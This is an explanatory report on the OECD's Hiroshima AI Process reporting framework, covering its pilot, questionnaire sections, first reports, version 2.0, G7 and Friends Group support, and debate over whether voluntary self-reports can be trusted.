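According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital ministers met in Trento, Italy, on 15 March 2024 and took up the promise to monitor how organisations applied the code, and their working group asked the OECD to find a suitable method. The OECD again used a questionnaire, but this time most respondents were companies and the questions followed the code's eleven actions. The 2023 survey therefore influenced this stage only through any influence it had on the code.

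Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. Five of the countries were G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the others were Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No organisation from Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year.

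The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. It then compared the draft with other reporting schemes, to spare companies from answering the same questions twice, and designed an online form. The G7 agreed on the final questionnaire in December, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

### What an organisation submits

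The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. In a guide for participants published in June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications matches each section to actions in the code:

| Section | What organisations describe | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How they classify risks and test for them | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | How they reduce risks, secure their systems, and protect privacy and intellectual property | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
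| 3. Transparency reporting | What they publish about a system's abilities, limits and data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | How they set policies, train staff and record incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | How users can recognise AI systems and AI-generated content | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment | What they spend on safety and on reducing social risks | 1, 8 |
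| 7. Human and global interests | How they support digital literacy and work on global problems | 9 |

Disinformation has no section of its own and comes in mainly through the fifth. Privacy and intellectual property share the second section with cybersecurity.

Organisations can take part if they are in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. They must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least once a year. The OECD publishes each report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, on its AI policy website.

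According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers, and a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance with the code.

Organisations face no penalty from the OECD or the G7 for staying out. A participating organisation can lose its listing if it misses the yearly update, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives false answers, or acts in a way that contradicts its report. Because the OECD does not check the substance of reports, a journalist, regulator or former employee would probably have to uncover false answers or contradictory conduct before an organisation was removed on those grounds.

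### What the first reports contained

The OECD published the first 19 reports on 22 April 2025, and a twentieth followed by June. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis from that September, is based on these 20 reports. Some later OECD pages count 25 reports, the total for the whole first round.

*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) lists the 20 participants. They include the American developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and seven Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Most of the others are smaller, and one is a preparatory school in South Korea. By May 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese and seven American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, and Meta had not reported. The results therefore describe a group of volunteers, who may well be more careful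 than the industry as a whole.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that most of the 20 organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Some larger firms were testing watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (records of a file's origin attached to the file) to identify AI-generated content. A notice inside a chatbot does little against disinformation, because people deceived by a fake image usually see it elsewhere. The governments had asked for research on this problem in 2023, but two years later few organisations had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

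Intellectual property is not among the OECD's ten main findings, even though most governments had named it as a risk and the questionnaire covers it. Some participants said little about training data. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that software providers whose customers control the data considered questions about it less relevant to them.

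Participants reported more on privacy measures, such as encrypting personal data and collecting less of it. But Bogen and colleagues found that companies tended to confirm that they had a privacy policy while giving little detail on what it involved, such as how they disguise personal information in training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed into it. This was partly because many questions in the questionnaire were about whether an organisation did something, not how it did it.

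The answers on security were more concrete. Many organisations had testers attack their systems, monitored them in real time, and used "zero-trust" designs, in which no user or device gets access without verification. Some developers of the most capable models had also set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Cybersecurity was an established profession long before generative AI, so companies could apply existing methods, but they had no comparable body of practice for tracing AI-generated images and text.

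### Version 2.0 and the position in late 2026

Participants in the first round were often unsure whether to describe one model or the whole company, and whether to write as a developer or as a user of other firms' models. The OECD revised the questionnaire in response, tested it with organisations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Many questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. The new version also separates organisations that build models from those that build applications or use AI, so that each can focus on the questions that apply to it. The OECD (2026) hopes this will attract smaller companies.

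By the launch, 57 organisations had promised to report. The OECD's list includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as many French organisations, such as the model developer Mistral AI and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. At least 26 of the 57 had therefore not yet kept their promise. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but has since moved the deadline to 15 January 2027.

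Version 2.0 has already produced figures that would have been hard to get from the first round's essay answers. It includes questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools, data and memory that an agent can reach, although much of the harm an agent can do depends on what it has access to.

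Japan's June 2026 guide should make reporting easier for newcomers. The ministry explains the purpose of each question and what a good answer might include, using examples from the first round, and defines technical terms. It acknowledges that the guide draws on answers to the first version of the questions, some of which have since changed.

### The G7 presidencies and the Friends Group

The G7 has continued to support the process, but with a different emphasis. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the leaders issued a statement on AI that was largely about adoption, especially by governments and small firms. Slides from Japan's communications ministry show that the statement mentioned the Hiroshima process twice, once as a source of tools for building trust between businesses and consumers, and once in connection with developing countries. The OECD says the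 leaders also committed to raising awareness of the reporting framework.

Canada then produced a toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. It identifies three of the code's actions as particularly hard for them: assessing risks beforehand, watching for problems afterwards, and working with technical standards. In 2026, under France's presidency, the OECD launched version 2.0 alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Paris. The G7 presented the code in 2023 mainly as a response to risk, but later presidencies seem to value the process at least as much for making businesses comfortable with AI.

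Outside the G7, Japan has gathered support through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Kishida Fumio launched at an OECD meeting in May 2024. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had 59 by November 2025. According to the Japanese ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), by March 2026 it had 66, along with a "Partners Community" of 38 companies and other organisations.

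Joining the group is easy because members only have to support the spirit of the Guiding Principles and the code. The group's plan for 2026 consists of voluntary activities, such as workshops on reporting and a study of how the framework fits with national rules. A country's membership does not guarantee that its companies can report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, that did not clearly meet the OECD's conditions for reporting, although three, as EU members, might qualify through the EU. The group's growth shows that governments find the principles acceptable, but it is poor evidence that developers follow them.

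### Can voluntary reports be trusted?

The main criticism of the framework is that reporting is voluntary and organisations describe themselves. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out more generally that non-binding guidelines do not guarantee compliance.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most of the answers were general and hard to verify, and organisations rarely distinguished what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their testing programmes but seldom gave results, such as error rates. Some of the largest developers, which had the most staff to answer the questions, gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead.

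Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all submitted reports, and its study is broadly sympathetic to the framework, so its criticisms are harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry. The study also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report. If organisations that know the framework well do not find reporting worth their time, the incentives to take part are probably weak.

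The OECD blog post *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes a June 2025 meeting in Tokyo where University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring the reports. Scores might give careful companies more credit, but several participants objected strongly. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and encourage them to write for the score. This objection is convenient for companies that would rank badly, but it is convincing while nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admitted its failures could score worse than one that hid them.

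Supporters reply that public reports in a common format help different countries' rules work together, which G7 ministers had set as an aim in April 2023. A company could prepare its evidence once and use it in several places, and governments could see which practices were already widespread. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, has argued that voluntary reporting can "reduce regulatory fragmentation". Business at OECD, which represents companies, and Salesforce support the framework for similar reasons. In a July 2026 post for the OECD, Salesforce's chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, calls fragmented regulation the main obstacle to responsible adoption.

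The best evidence for this reply comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. In June 2026 it compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) reports that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, were strongly or partly aligned with the rules. The overlap mostly saves work for companies that have already complied with EU law. They can reuse their evidence in a voluntary report, but the report does not discharge their legal duties.

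The reply is a good argument for a common format, and version 2.0 has made the reports easier to compare, but the reply does not address whether the answers are true. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. They also recommend that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or fund projects, which would give more developers a reason to take part.

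Habuka and Socol de la Osa finished their article in October 2024, before the framework opened, and concentrated on the code itself. They proposed six improvements:

- a common vocabulary for AI governance
- stronger frameworks for managing risk
- harmonised standards for each stage of an AI system's life
- better ways of involving the people and groups that AI affects
- specific means of redress for people whom AI harms
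- guidelines for governments' own use of AI

Work on the first proposal has begun on a small scale. Japan's guide includes a glossary, and participants in the first round asked the OECD for a shared one. The proposals on redress and government use go much further. None of the framework's seven sections is devoted to either subject, and companies cannot fulfil these proposals by reporting. People harmed by an AI system need a court, regulator or complaints body with the power to act, and governments would have to accept limits on themselves as well as on developers.
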